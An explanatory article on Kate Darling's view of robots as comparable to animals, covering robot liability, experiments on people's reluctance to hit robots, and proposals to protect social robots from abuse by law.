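# Kate Darling on robots as a new breed and the case for legal protection

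## Who is Kate Darling, and why does she compare robots to animals?

Kate Darling is a legal scholar who studies human-robot interaction, the field concerned with how people behave and feel toward robots. Her two central ideas are that people understand robots better by comparing them with animals than with humans, and that the law might one day protect some robots from abuse even though robots feel nothing. She has put forward the second idea since the early 2010s.

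Darling moved from the United States to Switzerland at nine, went to law school there and earned a doctorate at ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal institute of technology. She first researched the economics of copyright and patents. Robots began as a personal interest when, as a graduate student, she bought a robotic baby dinosaur and argued about machines with her friends. She later co-taught a course on robot ethics at Harvard Law School with the law professor Lawrence Lessig, and ran experiments at the MIT Media Lab on how people respond to lifelike machines. Many web pages still list her as working at the lab, but the MIT Media Lab's page *Kate Darling* lists her as a past member.

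She now leads the Robotics, Ethics and Society team at the Robotics and AI (RAI) Institute, according to Duke Sanford, a public policy school where she gave a lecture. Hyundai Motor Group (2022) launched the institute in August 2022 as the Boston Dynamics AI Institute. The carmaker and the robot manufacturer Boston Dynamics promised an initial investment of more than $400 million, and Boston Dynamics' founder, Marc Raibert, became the institute's head. Darling therefore studies the ethics of robots at an institute funded by robot makers, but the book and interviews in which she set out the comparison with animals date from 2021, before the institute existed.

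A social robot is a robot with a body, designed to interact with people through social cues such as voice, gaze or gesture. Anthropomorphism is the tendency to attribute feelings, intentions or other human qualities to nonhuman things. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. Most people think a dog has moral status and a hammer does not. The word "robot" has no agreed definition. Roboticists often describe a robot as a machine that can "sense, think, act", but many of them would not call a smartphone a robot, even though it arguably does all three. Most agree that a robot needs a body, and Darling writes mainly about machines that have one.

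### The argument of *The New Breed*

Darling gives the fullest statement of her view in *The New Breed* (2021; paperback 2022). The book starts from the complaint that Western science fiction films and novels have given nearly everyone a vivid picture of the robot as an artificial person. Darling thinks this picture affects how engineers design real machines and where companies put them. She also blames it when people misjudge what robots can do, fear for their jobs more than they need to, get confused about whether a machine can be guilty of something, and panic when somebody grows fond of one.

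Her main objection is to what she calls false determinism. People who assume that robots will replace workers and friends stop asking which robots to build and how to use them. They see replacement as inherent in the technology, but she thinks firms and governments choose it.

Darling starts from animals instead. For thousands of years people have worked with creatures that sense, learn and make their own decisions, sometimes unpredictably, and whose abilities differ from ours. People domesticated horses for their speed and strength, which let them do things they could not have done alone. Darling therefore advises robot builders to look for abilities that people lack and combine them with human ones.

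Her opening example about work is the honeyguide, an African bird that can digest wax. Honeyguides find wild beehives far better than people do, but they cannot open them. The bird gets a person's attention and leads the way to a hive, where the person takes the honey and the bird eats the comb and grubs. Her robotic examples include the driverless trucks that carry iron ore for the mining company Rio Tinto in the sparsely populated Pilbara region of Western Australia. People coordinate and monitor the trucks from a control centre in Perth, nearly a thousand miles to the south. The trucks fit the pattern less well than the honeyguide, which finds hives its partner would miss. A human driver could do the trucks' work, and the gain is that people can now work somewhere safer. Darling grants that such systems may change how many people a mine employs.

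As a military example, Darling often cites the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained pigeons to guide missiles in a project that never reached use. In Science Friday's *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), she said one could call it the first autonomous missile system, and added that she did not particularly admire such weapons. The case shows that people were handing decisions to things that sense and steer by themselves before computers existed. Mine-detecting dolphins are a gentler example, and bomb-disposal robots now do similar work while their operators stay at a distance.

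Her example for companionship is PARO, a robotic baby harp seal that responds to touch and makes small sounds. Nursing homes use it with dementia patients, often where they could not keep a live animal. Darling told Science Friday that it has calmed distressed patients who might otherwise have received medication, and that it has lowered people's blood pressure. Critics worry that it will replace care workers. She answers that PARO is a substitute for a therapy animal, and that a home that leaves a patient alone with it in place of a nurse is misusing it. She also draws on the history of pets. In Selinger (2021), *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, an interview with the philosopher Evan Selinger, she recalled that some psychologists once warned, wrongly, that Americans who grew too attached to their dogs would lose the capacity for warm relations with other people.

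Darling compares robots to animals without claiming that they are alike in general. She writes that robots "suffer no differently than a kitchen blender". A dog can learn to fetch a ball but will never vacuum a floor, and it copes with surprises better than any machine she knew of in 2021. She also told WIRED that year that robots, unlike animals, are made by corporations and can pass on their owners' secrets.

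### Who answers when a robot does harm?

Darling also applies the comparison to law. For hundreds of years in the Middle Ages, courts tried animals for crimes. A pig that had chewed off a child's ear, or a swarm of locusts that had ruined a harvest, could face a trial much like a human defendant's, with defence lawyers and a jury. According to WIRED, the authorities summoned insects by sending someone to shout the summons into the countryside. Courts acquitted some animals and sentenced others to death.

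People now find these trials ridiculous, because an animal cannot follow human morals and it makes no sense to punish it for failing to. Darling sees a similar mistake in proposals to hold a robot accountable for the damage it does. Some would make the robot a legal entity with its own rights and responsibilities, like a corporation. Others would have engineers program it to obey human morals, which she thought in 2021 was not feasible any time soon. The reasoning is roughly that nobody could have foreseen what the machine did, so no person is at fault and the machine itself must bear the responsibility.

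Animal law shows that people can be held responsible for harm they did not foresee. Some of the earliest known laws, written on clay tablets, already made a person answer for an ox that wandered into the street and gored a passer-by. Darling told Selinger that blaming a runaway robot is as absurd as blaming a tiger that a zookeeper carelessly let out of its cage.

Legal systems have generally held owners liable for harm their animals cause in one of two ways. The philosopher John Danaher explains both with the case of a horse that bolts through a farmers' market, in *Are robots like animals?* (2019) on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. Under strict liability, the owner pays even if he did nothing wrong. Under negligence, he pays only if he fell short of some standard of care, for instance by leading a nervous horse through a crowd on a worn rope.

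Suppose a restaurant's delivery robot swerves when a child runs past on a busy pavement, and it knocks down an elderly man, who breaks his wrist. Neither the restaurant nor the manufacturer had foreseen that particular swerve. People who think of the robot as a kind of person will ask whether its decision was reasonable, and if it wasn't, they will blame a thing that has no money and nothing to lose. Comparing the robot to an ox leads them to ask who trained it and who sent it out. Under strict liability, the restaurant pays for the injury. Under negligence, the man has to show some failure, for example that the restaurant ignored earlier near misses or that the manufacturer never tested how the robot swerves among pedestrians.

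Similar incidents date back to the 1970s, when offices began using 600-pound mail robots. The robots rolled slowly along the corridors, beeping, and often ran into staff or pinned them against the wall. The last of them stayed in service until 2016. After the first few accidents, an office manager could have foreseen more.

The ox comparison does not settle how the restaurant and the manufacturer should divide liability, because an ox has an owner and perhaps a trainer, but no designer. Darling leans toward holding the people who build the machines responsible. On self-driving cars, she told Science Friday that we should look to the manufacturer, "the trainer", and warned against blaming a driver who must watch the road all the time while the car does 99 per cent of the work. But according to Publishers Weekly's review of her book *The New Breed* (2021), she wants both creators and users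 to answer for machines that misbehave, and fears a future in which companies escape responsibility by claiming that the robot did it.

The philosopher John Sullins, whose argument the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, regards a guide dog as morally praiseworthy in its own right. He concludes that an autonomous robot in a similar position is more than a tool and carries part of the moral responsibility for what it does. Darling reaches the opposite conclusion from the same class of animals. History does not settle the disagreement, since it includes both the pig trials and the ox laws. The case against the trials rests on a judgement that pigs cannot understand a legal duty. Anyone who applies that lesson to robots has to make the same judgement about the particular machine, which is easy for a delivery robot.

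### Does it matter that animals suffer and robots do not?

Three years before the book came out, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018) argued in *Why robots should not be treated like animals* that such comparisons are misleading. According to a summary by the research project ViSmedia, *Robots Should not be Treated Like Animals*, they accept that people can train both robots and animals, grow attached to both, and get help or harm from both. But they argue that animals, unlike robots, which are machines, are sentient organisms whose moral status comes from their capacity to suffer, so the comparison fails on the most important point. Later robots may have internal states that someone calls suffering, but in Johnson and Verdicchio's view the word will only be a metaphor.

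Danaher objects that Johnson and Verdicchio assert that robots cannot be sentient but offer little argument for it. He holds a view he calls ethical behaviourism, which says that judgements about sentience have to rest on behaviour because nobody has direct access to the feelings of another creature, human or otherwise. If a robot consistently behaved as a sentient animal does, and nothing else in its behaviour gave reason to doubt its sentience, people should treat it as having moral status. He does not say that the robots of 2019 passed this test.

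Danaher ranks behaviour above every other kind of evidence, so under his rule, how a whimper came about would count for little. This is awkward because a toymaker who builds a doll that whimpers when dropped can explain the whimper completely without mentioning pain. Nobody can do that for a dog, which looks like a good reason to trust the dog's whimper more.

Darling does not need to win this argument, because she agrees with Johnson and Verdicchio about present-day robots, and her blender remark concedes their premise. Their objection applies to people who reason that robots have some moral status because they resemble animals, which have it. Darling instead argues for protecting robots from abuse because of the effects on people.

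The objection about liability bears more directly on Darling's argument. Johnson and Verdicchio agree that makers and owners should pay for the harm that robots do, but they reject the comparison with an ox as the reason. An animal's owner trains a creature he did not create, whereas people create every part of a robot, understand its circuits and write its instructions. They argue that robots are "manufactured products with some degree of unpredictability" and that the law should treat them as such.

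Danaher doubts that the line is so clear. Breeders have shaped domestic animals for many generations, so a sheepdog is not simply natural. Robot builders work in teams, rely on hardware and software that other people made, and sometimes cannot tell how their own systems work. Knowing how a creature works also does not make anyone responsible for it. Biologists have mapped the nervous system of the tiny worm *C. elegans*, but nobody holds them responsible for what the worm does.

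Danaher then discusses the neuroscientist José Delgado, who once stopped a bull's charge by using a radio transmitter to activate electrodes he had implanted in its brain. Farmers could in principle prevent injuries by fitting their own bulls with something similar, but the law does not require it. Danaher suggests the main reason is that it would be cruel. So how much control we demand of owners depends on the moral status of what they own. Danaher counts this insight in favour of comparing robots to animals, since he reached it by thinking about bulls.

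It also gives Johnson and Verdicchio part of what they wanted. If a delivery robot feels nothing, it isn't cruel to limit its speed, record all its movements and fit it with a remote off switch. The law can require manufacturers to do all of this, though it could not decently require the equivalent of a horse owner. The rules for animals therefore set too low a standard for robots. They are still useful for answering a company that uses its machine's autonomy as an excuse, since horse owners have never escaped liability that way. Danaher makes much the same point.

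### How reviewers received the book

Critics most liked the comparison for correcting false expectations. Michael Marinetto (2021), reviewing *The New Breed* for *Times Higher Education*, likened Darling to Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who mocked the early promises of AI research in 1965, and thought animals were a better model for robots than people are. Amanda Turnbull (2022), in a law-journal review, highlighted the book's attack on false determinism and its idea of robots as a new strain of agent instead of substitutes for humans. Publishers Weekly, however, called the book "upbeat if inconsistent" and complained of tangents, including one on the cat lady stereotype. These complaints are more about the book's coherence than its central claim. Beba Cibralic (2022), writing in a philosophy journal, found its arguments "not always persuasive" but worth debating.

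The comparison can correct false expectations of robots as long as their abilities differ from ours and people can work with them on those terms, whether or not robots can suffer. It is harder to extend to duties toward robots, as ZDNet's *The New Breed book review* shows, though the review is friendly to Darling. A dog needs exercise, so a game of fetch is good for it. A mechanical dog needs none, so an owner who stops playing with it neglects nobody, and the reviewer concludes that the game is purely for the owner's benefit.

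This is why the last third of the book, on violence, empathy and rights, can puzzle a reader who remembers the blender. Marinetto called the turn to robot welfare "curious but important". Darling uses animals there largely to predict how people will treat robots. Western societies have protected the animals they happened to feel for while continuing to eat meat, and she expects them to treat robots just as inconsistently. She told Selinger that she was not recommending this.

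Darling's comparison to animals depends on what robots can do, and that is changing. In 2021 she said that a factory robot can't deal with a screw that falls on the floor, and that a human shape is mostly not useful for a robot. Boston Dynamics (2025) has since announced a partnership with her own institute to teach the humanoid robot Atlas ways of moving and handling objects that carry over from one task to another. A robot that can do most of what a person can do is harder to think of as an ox. People may still divide the work as she suggests. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry the laundry and coffee while the human staff sit and talk with the residents. They add that this will remain fiction unless engineers can make such robots safe.

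## What do experiments show about empathy for robots?

Darling became curious about empathy for robots after an incident in her living room with her Pleo, a robotic toy dinosaur with big eyes, rubbery skin and a sensor that detects when somebody tips it over. She told a friend to hold it up by the tail, and it squirmed and whimpered. Although she knew exactly what it was programmed to do, she asked him to put it down, and then they both petted it.

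Darling was invited in 2012 to give a workshop at Lift, a conference in Geneva, where she tried something similar on strangers. *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, an excerpt from her book (Darling, 2021), describes how she and Hannes Gassert, one of the organisers, divided about 30 people into five groups and gave each a Pleo. The groups named their dinosaurs, played with them and dressed them up for a fashion show. After about 45 minutes, Darling and Gassert had everyone leash the robots to the table legs and go for coffee. When people came back, the two told them that the robots had tried to escape and deserved a beating.

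None of the participants would do more than tap a Pleo, a robot dinosaur. One picked up her group's Pleo and held it, and another took out the batteries, explaining a little sheepishly that she wanted to spare it the pain. The hosts then uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet, and said that participants could save their own group's robot by smashing another group's. One woman agreed, but she stopped mid-swing and petted the robot instead. A man struck his own group's Pleo with the hatchet only after the hosts threatened to destroy all five. Yet most participants said afterwards that legal protection for robots would be ridiculous.

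Darling writes that the workshop "wasn't science". She and Gassert had no comparison group that was given a motionless dinosaur, or a dinosaur that nobody had just spent 45 minutes dressing up. They had expected some people to hit the robots straight away, so they improvised after the first refusals. Participants could see what the others were doing and giggled throughout, so some may have been playing along. Some may also have been reluctant to break an expensive toy, though Darling thinks this unlikely.

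She also describes a demonstration on the radio programme *Radiolab* that did include a comparison. The hosts asked six children to hold a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby upside down. A Furby is a furry robotic toy that says it is scared when somebody turns it over. The children held the doll until their arms got tired, the Furby for about a minute and the hamster for about eight seconds. Some of them, however, thought the Furby might really feel something.

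Stereophile's *Bonding With the Machine* quotes an account of a test in which a mine-clearing robot lost a leg each time it blew up a mine, then picked itself up and continued on its remaining legs. The roboticist Mark Tilden was delighted with it. When the robot was dragging itself forward on its last leg, the Army colonel in command stopped the test, calling it inhumane. This is a secondhand anecdote about one officer, but he had no reason to play along, and he had neither named the robot nor made it a costume.

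### The Hexbug experiment

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) tested such reactions under controlled conditions in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*. They asked 101 people to use a mallet to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that scuttles like an insect. They chose the toy partly because it has little immediate charm, unlike a baby dinosaur.

The researchers randomly assigned people to six conditions, with 16 to 18 people in each. Participants watched a Hexbug that either moved or lay still. Some then read nothing about it. Others read that this was Frank, who was friendly but easily distracted, liked the colour red and had recently played with some other bugs. A third group read that "this object" had been around the lab for months and had behaved oddly since it got out of the building the week before. The experimenter then handed each participant the mallet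 and ordered them to strike "Frank" or "the object". The researchers timed the pause between the end of the order and the blow.

People waited an average of 5.44 seconds after reading about Frank and 6.06 seconds after reading the story of past experience, compared with 3.53 seconds with no story. Movement made no significant difference, with averages of 4.84 seconds for moving toys and 5.13 for still ones. The stories had the most effect when the toy lay still. People then waited 6.45 seconds with a story and 2.58 without. When the toy moved, they waited 5.05 seconds with a story and 4.44 without, which is too close to count as a difference.

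Participants may have hesitated out of compassion, but those who had just read about a robot's adventures might also have taken it for a sophisticated machine and been reluctant to break something valuable. To separate the two motives, the researchers used a standard questionnaire to measure empathic concern, a person's general tendency to feel compassion for others. If people were worried only about the price, compassionate participants should have waited no longer than the rest. But the half with the higher scores waited 6.39 seconds, while the other half waited 3.55. Among people who saw a still toy, empathic concern correlated moderately with hesitation if they had read a story (0.37) and slightly negatively if they had not (−0.12).

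The result for empathic concern is fairly strong, since it held after a correction for testing several parts of the questionnaire. The overall effect of the stories is weaker. Researchers usually accept a difference if chance alone would produce one as large less than 5 per cent of the time. The figures for the two stories were 4.5 and 4.7 per cent, but they come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double both figures, putting them above 5 per cent. The contrast for still toys is much clearer, but the researchers found it in an analysis they had not planned in advance.

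The researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists, so the sample is weak evidence about the wider public. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the test, and sparing Frank may have led some to rate their own compassion more highly. The researchers coded each refusal as one second longer than the longest measured pause. This doesn't harm their statistical tests, which use only the order of the times, but it makes the averages in seconds partly arbitrary.

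The choice of toy may be why movement had no apparent effect. Several participants mentioned disliking cockroaches or bugs, and seeing the Hexbug scuttle may have made them more willing to hit it while making others more reluctant. The researchers also suggest that the moving toy disappointed people who had just read about its exploits.

In *'Who's Johnny?'* (2015), Darling took the experiment as a sign that a human name or story can change people's responses to a robot. She later wrote that compassionate people hesitated especially when the toy had a name. The data are better evidence for the effect of a story than for the effect of a name. The text about "this object" contained no name and worked at least as well as the one about Frank, and the analysis of compassionate people combined the two texts.

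### Why do people hesitate?

Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked people directly what had held them back from hitting a robot. Their 65 participants in Glasgow each spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, which mimed playing a saxophone and helped them make a shopping list. The experimenter then handed them a mallet and asked them to hit Pepper hard on the head once. As soon as participants stood up to do so, the experimenter stopped them and interviewed them.

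Only three people refused. Thirty said they needed time to take in the instruction, 25 thought about the cost, and 18 were distracted by the mallet, which some had expected to be plastic. Seven were working out how to do the most damage. But 16 felt some connection to Pepper, and 33 spoke of it as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. Many of those who stood up did not want to hit it, but they thought the experiment required them to.

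Cost probably mattered less with the Hexbug, a small toy that the researchers gave to participants as payment. A bigger problem is that people need time to absorb a strange order. Someone who has just read about Frank's favourite colour has more to puzzle over when told to hit him with a mallet, and may pause longer without feeling sorry for him. This would not explain why compassionate people waited longer, but they may also be more considerate about other people's property, so the questionnaire separates sympathy for the robot from concern for property less cleanly than its users hoped.

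Different studies also link the reaction to different kinds of empathy. In the Hexbug experiment, only empathic concern predicted hesitation. When Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed people videos of robot "torture", the reactions correlated with a tendency to identify with fictional characters. In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) found a link with personal distress, the tendency to become anxious when others are in trouble. They showed 39 students photographs of human and robot faces, some with a needle piercing the skin or casing, and recorded activity at the front of the brain. At one of 20 measuring points, students who were more easily distressed responded more strongly to the pierced faces, both human and robot.

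The students' brain activity did not differ significantly between humans and robots. It also did not differ between pierced and untouched faces, so the result does not show that the brain treats human and robot pain alike. In their ratings, the students did distinguish pierced faces from untouched ones, and they judged that the humans were in more pain than the robots.

### Do stories and movement work elsewhere?

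In *Feeling with a robot*, Schömbs, Klein and Roesler (2023) tested a story much like Frank's in a setting without violence. They preregistered the study and had 180 people solve a puzzle online by following filmed instructions from either the humanlike robot Pepper or an industrial robot arm. Half read a story about the robot, Charlie, who was always friendly and had just enjoyed board games with his robot friends. The others read a technical description. Neither the story nor the humanlike body significantly raised empathy. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition for the robot's benefit or write in its guestbook. Of the 90 people who had read the story, 57 did one or the other, compared with 54 of the 90 who had read the technical description.

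Unlike in the Hexbug experiment, nobody threatened the robot, Charlie. The story may also have failed to make Charlie seem more human, because people who read it did not rate the robot as more humanlike than the others did. Earlier experiments that Schömbs and colleagues describe had mixed results. In one, people gave more money to repair a robot when they had read a technical description of it. In another, people were less willing to sacrifice a robot to save human lives if the researchers had described it in human terms. With chatbots, *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) reports that a human identity raised average emotional empathy from 3.71 to 4.34. Stories can affect how people respond to machines, but designers cannot rely on this effect.

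Movement had a much clearer effect in *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), in which 40 students switched off a robot arm. While each student sorted screws, the arm leaned in as if interested. For half the students, the switch cut all the motors at once and the arm collapsed. For the others, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the power went off. Of the 20 who saw it collapse, 17 described the shutdown negatively, mostly in terms of dying. Only three of the 20 who saw it fold did so, and most of the rest said it was going to sleep or returning to its place.

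The arm had no face, name or backstory, but it had seemed to follow what the students were doing, while a Hexbug scuttles about regardless of what people do. Oberlender and Erel also compared two ways of moving, whereas Darling and her colleagues compared moving with lying still. How a robot moves may therefore matter more than whether it moves. However, the students were describing what they saw, and someone who says a machine "died" may feel little about it.

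### Reactions to videos of robot abuse

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, also tested whether a robot's shape changes how people feel when somebody mistreats it. They recruited 201 people online, with an average age of 44, and showed each one of three videos lasting about 35 seconds. In one, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot until it fell. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid made by Unitree. Participants rated the robot and their own feelings, and the researchers used software to detect angry expressions through their webcams.

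| Robot in the video | Perceived humanness | Reported anger | Reported guilt | Brief angry expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Two-legged | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

People reported clearly more anger over the two-legged robot and the humanoid than over the spider. For guilt, only the difference between the two-legged robot and the spider was statistically significant. People also found the two-legged robot the creepiest, and it drew the most angry expressions. The "uncanny valley" in the title is the idea that machines that look almost human put people off. If the two-legged robot had that effect, people still got angry on its behalf.

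The videos differed in how the attackers behaved as well as in the robots' shape. The people in the two-legged and humanoid videos laughed as they attacked, while the person with the spider took it apart methodically. A viewer who hates bullying might react to the laughter whatever the robot looked like. There were also no videos of the same robots not being harmed. That comparison matters because Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, confirmed in two replications that people think a robot has more capacity for pain when they see somebody harm it. They found no evidence that the effect was larger for robots that simulated emotions.

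Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, also examined participants' moral outlook. They scored people as more "progressive" the more they valued care and fairness over loyalty, authority and purity. Progressive participants were more willing to interact physically with the robots, but the robot's form affected anger in much the same way for both groups. The paper reports the same number of participants, average age and average anger as the 2025 one, so it almost certainly analyses the same experiment rather than replicating it.

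Participants also said whether the law should protect robots. Those who watched the spider mostly thought existing property law was enough, though some wanted rules to discourage cruelty. Of the 68 less progressive people who watched either of the other robots, roughly 40 per cent supported some form of protection. The 63 more progressive people who watched those robots tended to say protection should depend on later developments, such as robots becoming sentient or joining families at home.

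The 2025 paper says that the Unitree robot prompted a debate about "quasi-animal rights", but it describes the robot as humanoid in one place and four-legged in another. The 2026 paper identifies it as the G1, a humanoid, so a resemblance to animals cannot explain why some viewers compared the attack to animal abuse. One opponent of protection said that a toaster that looks human is still a toaster.

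Several participants predicted that people who bully robots will go on to bully animals or people, an effect called spillover. These studies measured how people feel about robots and behave toward them, but none tested for spillover.

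## Why would the law protect a robot that feels nothing?

In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) asked whether people's habit of projecting emotions onto robots could lead to limited legal protection for them, modeled on animal abuse laws. She used "Legal Rights" in the title when she presented the paper at We Robot, a conference at the University of Miami, but changed it to "Legal Protection" before the paper came out in a book in 2016. The later title suits the paper better because Darling did not claim that robots had moral status. According to *Silicon Rights* (2012), a law blog post that reprints long passages of the original, she called the protection she had in mind "second-order rights".

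In the paper, Darling predicts that people may come to demand protection for robots they are fond of, and she argues that cruelty to robots may make people crueller to one another. The prediction could come true even if the argument is mistaken, and neither implies that anyone can wrong a robot.

### The prediction from animal law

In an essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, Darling argued that legal protection for animals follows human attachment more closely than biology, though people often assume that the law protects animals because they suffer. Many Americans are appalled at the idea of eating horses and support bans on slaughtering them for meat, but they eat cows, and no biological difference between the two animals justifies treating them differently. Early campaigns to save the whales attracted few supporters until people heard recordings of whale song. Darling reasoned that if attachment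 can lead to legal protection for an animal regardless of its capacities, it might one day do the same for a robot.

Horses, cows and whales can all suffer, so Darling's examples show attachment deciding which sentient animals the law protects, but not leading a legislature to protect something that feels nothing. Darling anticipated that many people would limit protection to things that can suffer. There is some evidence that they might not, from a survey cited by Mamak (2022) in *Should violence against robots be banned?* Online users mostly opposed rights for robots and AI but favoured protecting them from cruelty.

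Darling wrote that whether legislators should give people such a law depends on what law is for. If law is a social contract that records what most people prefer, strong public demand is reason enough. If its purpose is to steer people toward the greater good, legislators first have to weigh the proposal's benefits against its drawbacks. She thought there could be a practical reason to meet the demand even then, because people who feel the law ignores something they care about may stop obeying it.

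### The indirect argument

Darling takes her argument about cruelty from Immanuel Kant, who thought that only rational beings have moral status. A dog feels pain but cannot reason about right and wrong, so in Kant's view a man who shoots his dog when it is too old to work does not wrong the dog. But he damages the humane feelings he needs in dealing with people. In Darling's summary, "if we treat animals in inhumane ways, we become inhumane persons". She thinks the same reasoning extends to robotic companions.

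The philosopher Tobias Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets the argument out in steps, using "sentient-like" for robots that look and behave as if they could feel:

1. If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat humans badly.
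3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

Flattery answers that Johnson and Verdicchio's objection about suffering does not affect these steps, because Kant never based his argument on the dog's pain. The argument depends on whether the first step is true, which is a question about human psychology.

This conclusion alone does not justify a law. If governments banned everything that makes people more likely to mistreat each other, they would have to ban drinking a third beer and many stressful jobs, including police work. Flattery raises this problem himself and does not claim to have solved it, but he thinks the argument could still justify protecting the most lifelike robots.

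Darling's most concrete argument concerns small children. When a toddler kicks a robotic pet, the parents step in partly because the toy was expensive and partly because the child might go on to kick a cat or another child. Parents can handle this themselves at home, but Darling suggested that a general law would set the same standard elsewhere. It might also spare a child who loves her robot at home from seeing older children "torturing" one just like it in the playground.

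### What would the law forbid?

Property law already protects a robot from everyone except its owner. Darling's proposal would also restrict the owner, much as animal abuse laws stop farmers from mistreating their own chickens. In 2012 she suggested protecting robots that have a body, behave with some autonomy, and are designed specifically to interact socially with people.

A Pleo meets all three conditions. A Roomba vacuum cleaner and most military robots fail the last one, although soldiers have awarded some military robots promotions and Purple Hearts. A chatbot doesn't qualify because it has no body. Darling admitted that her definition might be too broad, or might leave out robots that people want to protect.

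Darling insists on a body because people react more viscerally to something in the room with them than to a character on a screen. But the body may not need to be very lifelike. In *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), participants felt about as much sympathy for a smart speaker as for a robot. Across all conditions, 52 per cent thought the speaker had been mistreated, compared with 42 per cent for the robot and 33 per cent for a tablet, though only the gap between speaker and tablet was statistically significant. A speaker is still a physical object, so we can't conclude much about chatbots from this.

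Darling also conceded several drawbacks. Legislators would have to decide what counts as mistreatment, or as a robot's "death", while the technology kept changing. Enforcement would cost money, and limits on what owners may do could discourage research and investment. Alternatively, protection could raise the market value of social robots, which would speed their spread and give companies more chances to exploit people's attachment to them.

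Mamak, a legal scholar, proposes a narrower law that would ban violence against life-like robots only in public. His draft reads roughly: "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall be subject to punishment." He models it on Polish rules against public nudity, swearing and drinking, all of which people may do at home. The ban is meant to spare bystanders an unpleasant sight. Offenders would get a fine or a reprimand but no criminal record, and accidents and art would be exempt.

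Suppose a man takes a hammer to a robot dinosaur.

| Whose robot, and where | Property law | Darling's model | Mamak's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own, at home | Allowed | Forbidden if it counts as mistreatment | Allowed |
| His own, in a park | Allowed | Forbidden if it counts as mistreatment | Forbidden |
| His neighbour's | Forbidden as damage to property | Forbidden on both grounds | Forbidden as damage to property, and as violence if he does it in public |

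Animal abuse law does not settle what counts as mistreatment. As Darling told the podcaster Lex Fridman in an early 2020 interview, people may shoot their own dog but in most places may not torture it. By analogy, the man could scrap his dinosaur but not torment it. Since it feels nothing either way, the difference has to be in how it behaves. If he takes the batteries out first, it doesn't squirm or whimper, and it is hard to see how destroying it would make him callous to suffering. So a law based on the indirect argument would have to forbid making a robot act hurt rather than forbid damaging it.

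The two proposals differ most over what happens at home. If the danger is that people form cruel habits, a man who beats his robot dinosaur at home every evening is the most worrying case and the one the police are least likely to discover. Mamak's proposal would allow this because nobody else has to watch.

Mamak also replaces Darling's definition with a test of whether a robot looks life-like, since a passer-by often cannot tell whether it has a social role. A robot shaped like a loaf of bread would get no protection, however sophisticated it was. But the test might also exclude K5, a security robot shaped roughly like a large egg on wheels. One of his own examples of violence is a drunk person repeatedly kicking K5 in California in 2019.

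Either proposal would add little in many cases, because destroying a neighbour's robot is already a crime. Mamak's ban would matter mainly for kicks and shoves that leave no serious damage, and for owners who attack their own robots in the street.

No law yet appears to protect robots from their owners. Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, in 2017, but this did not establish what her makers may do to her. The Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI that has no legal force, says that new technologies should not encourage cruelty to robots that look and act like people or animals.

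### Does cruelty to robots spill over to people?

Darling supports the indirect argument by citing the many American states whose laws on reporting abuse recognise a link between animal abuse and child abuse. The philosopher Paula Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, replies that this link is only a correlation. Generally aggressive people may hurt both animals and children without one causing the other. The argument is also harder to apply to robots, because people believe that a dog yelps in pain but know that a robot feels none.

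Sweeney suggests thinking of a social robot as a mechanical object with a fictional character laid over it. Someone who pities a Roomba stuck under the sofa has imagined a creature with frustrated wishes, much as a reader imagines a character in a novel. The feeling can be strong, but it doesn't last. A cinema audience may weep at a death and laugh about it minutes later. If robots are like fiction in this way, people have long practice in keeping such feelings separate from how they treat others.

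Flattery answers that moral reactions depend much more on what people see than on what they believe. Many viewers were upset when an employee kicked Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot in a 2015 video, even though they knew it could not suffer. He thinks that people who keep suppressing such reactions may weaken them, and will then feel less restraint when a human is in pain.

The experiments on empathy support the first half of this argument, but none tested whether people's hesitation to hit a robot weakens with practice. Cinema audiences also react to things they know aren't real, so the reactions of Spot's viewers are not evidence against Sweeney's view.

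Coghlan and colleagues take a position in between. In *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, a University of Melbourne article for general readers, they accept that people can pity or despise a fictional character without believing that it experiences anything. But they see some reason to think that robots can make people, especially children, kinder or crueller, particularly towards animals.

Sweeney's main evidence comes from video games. After several US school shootings at the end of the twentieth century, almost 200 articles blamed violent games, while few mentioned the killers' depression or isolation. She cites research that adolescents who play games, including violent ones, tend to be closer to their families, use fewer drugs and have better mental health. This weakens the claim that games are generally harmful, but it is a correlation, and happier teenagers may have more time and money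 for games.

Flattery cites a 2020 resolution by the American Psychological Association that links violent games to more aggression and less empathy, though some studies contradict it. Nobody has shown that the games cause serious violence, but a direct test would have to give players the chance to assault someone, and no ethics board would approve that. He considers cruelty to animals a better comparison, since robots and animals both have bodies. But he concedes that research on animal cruelty has not established the direction of causation, and that he knows of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat humans.

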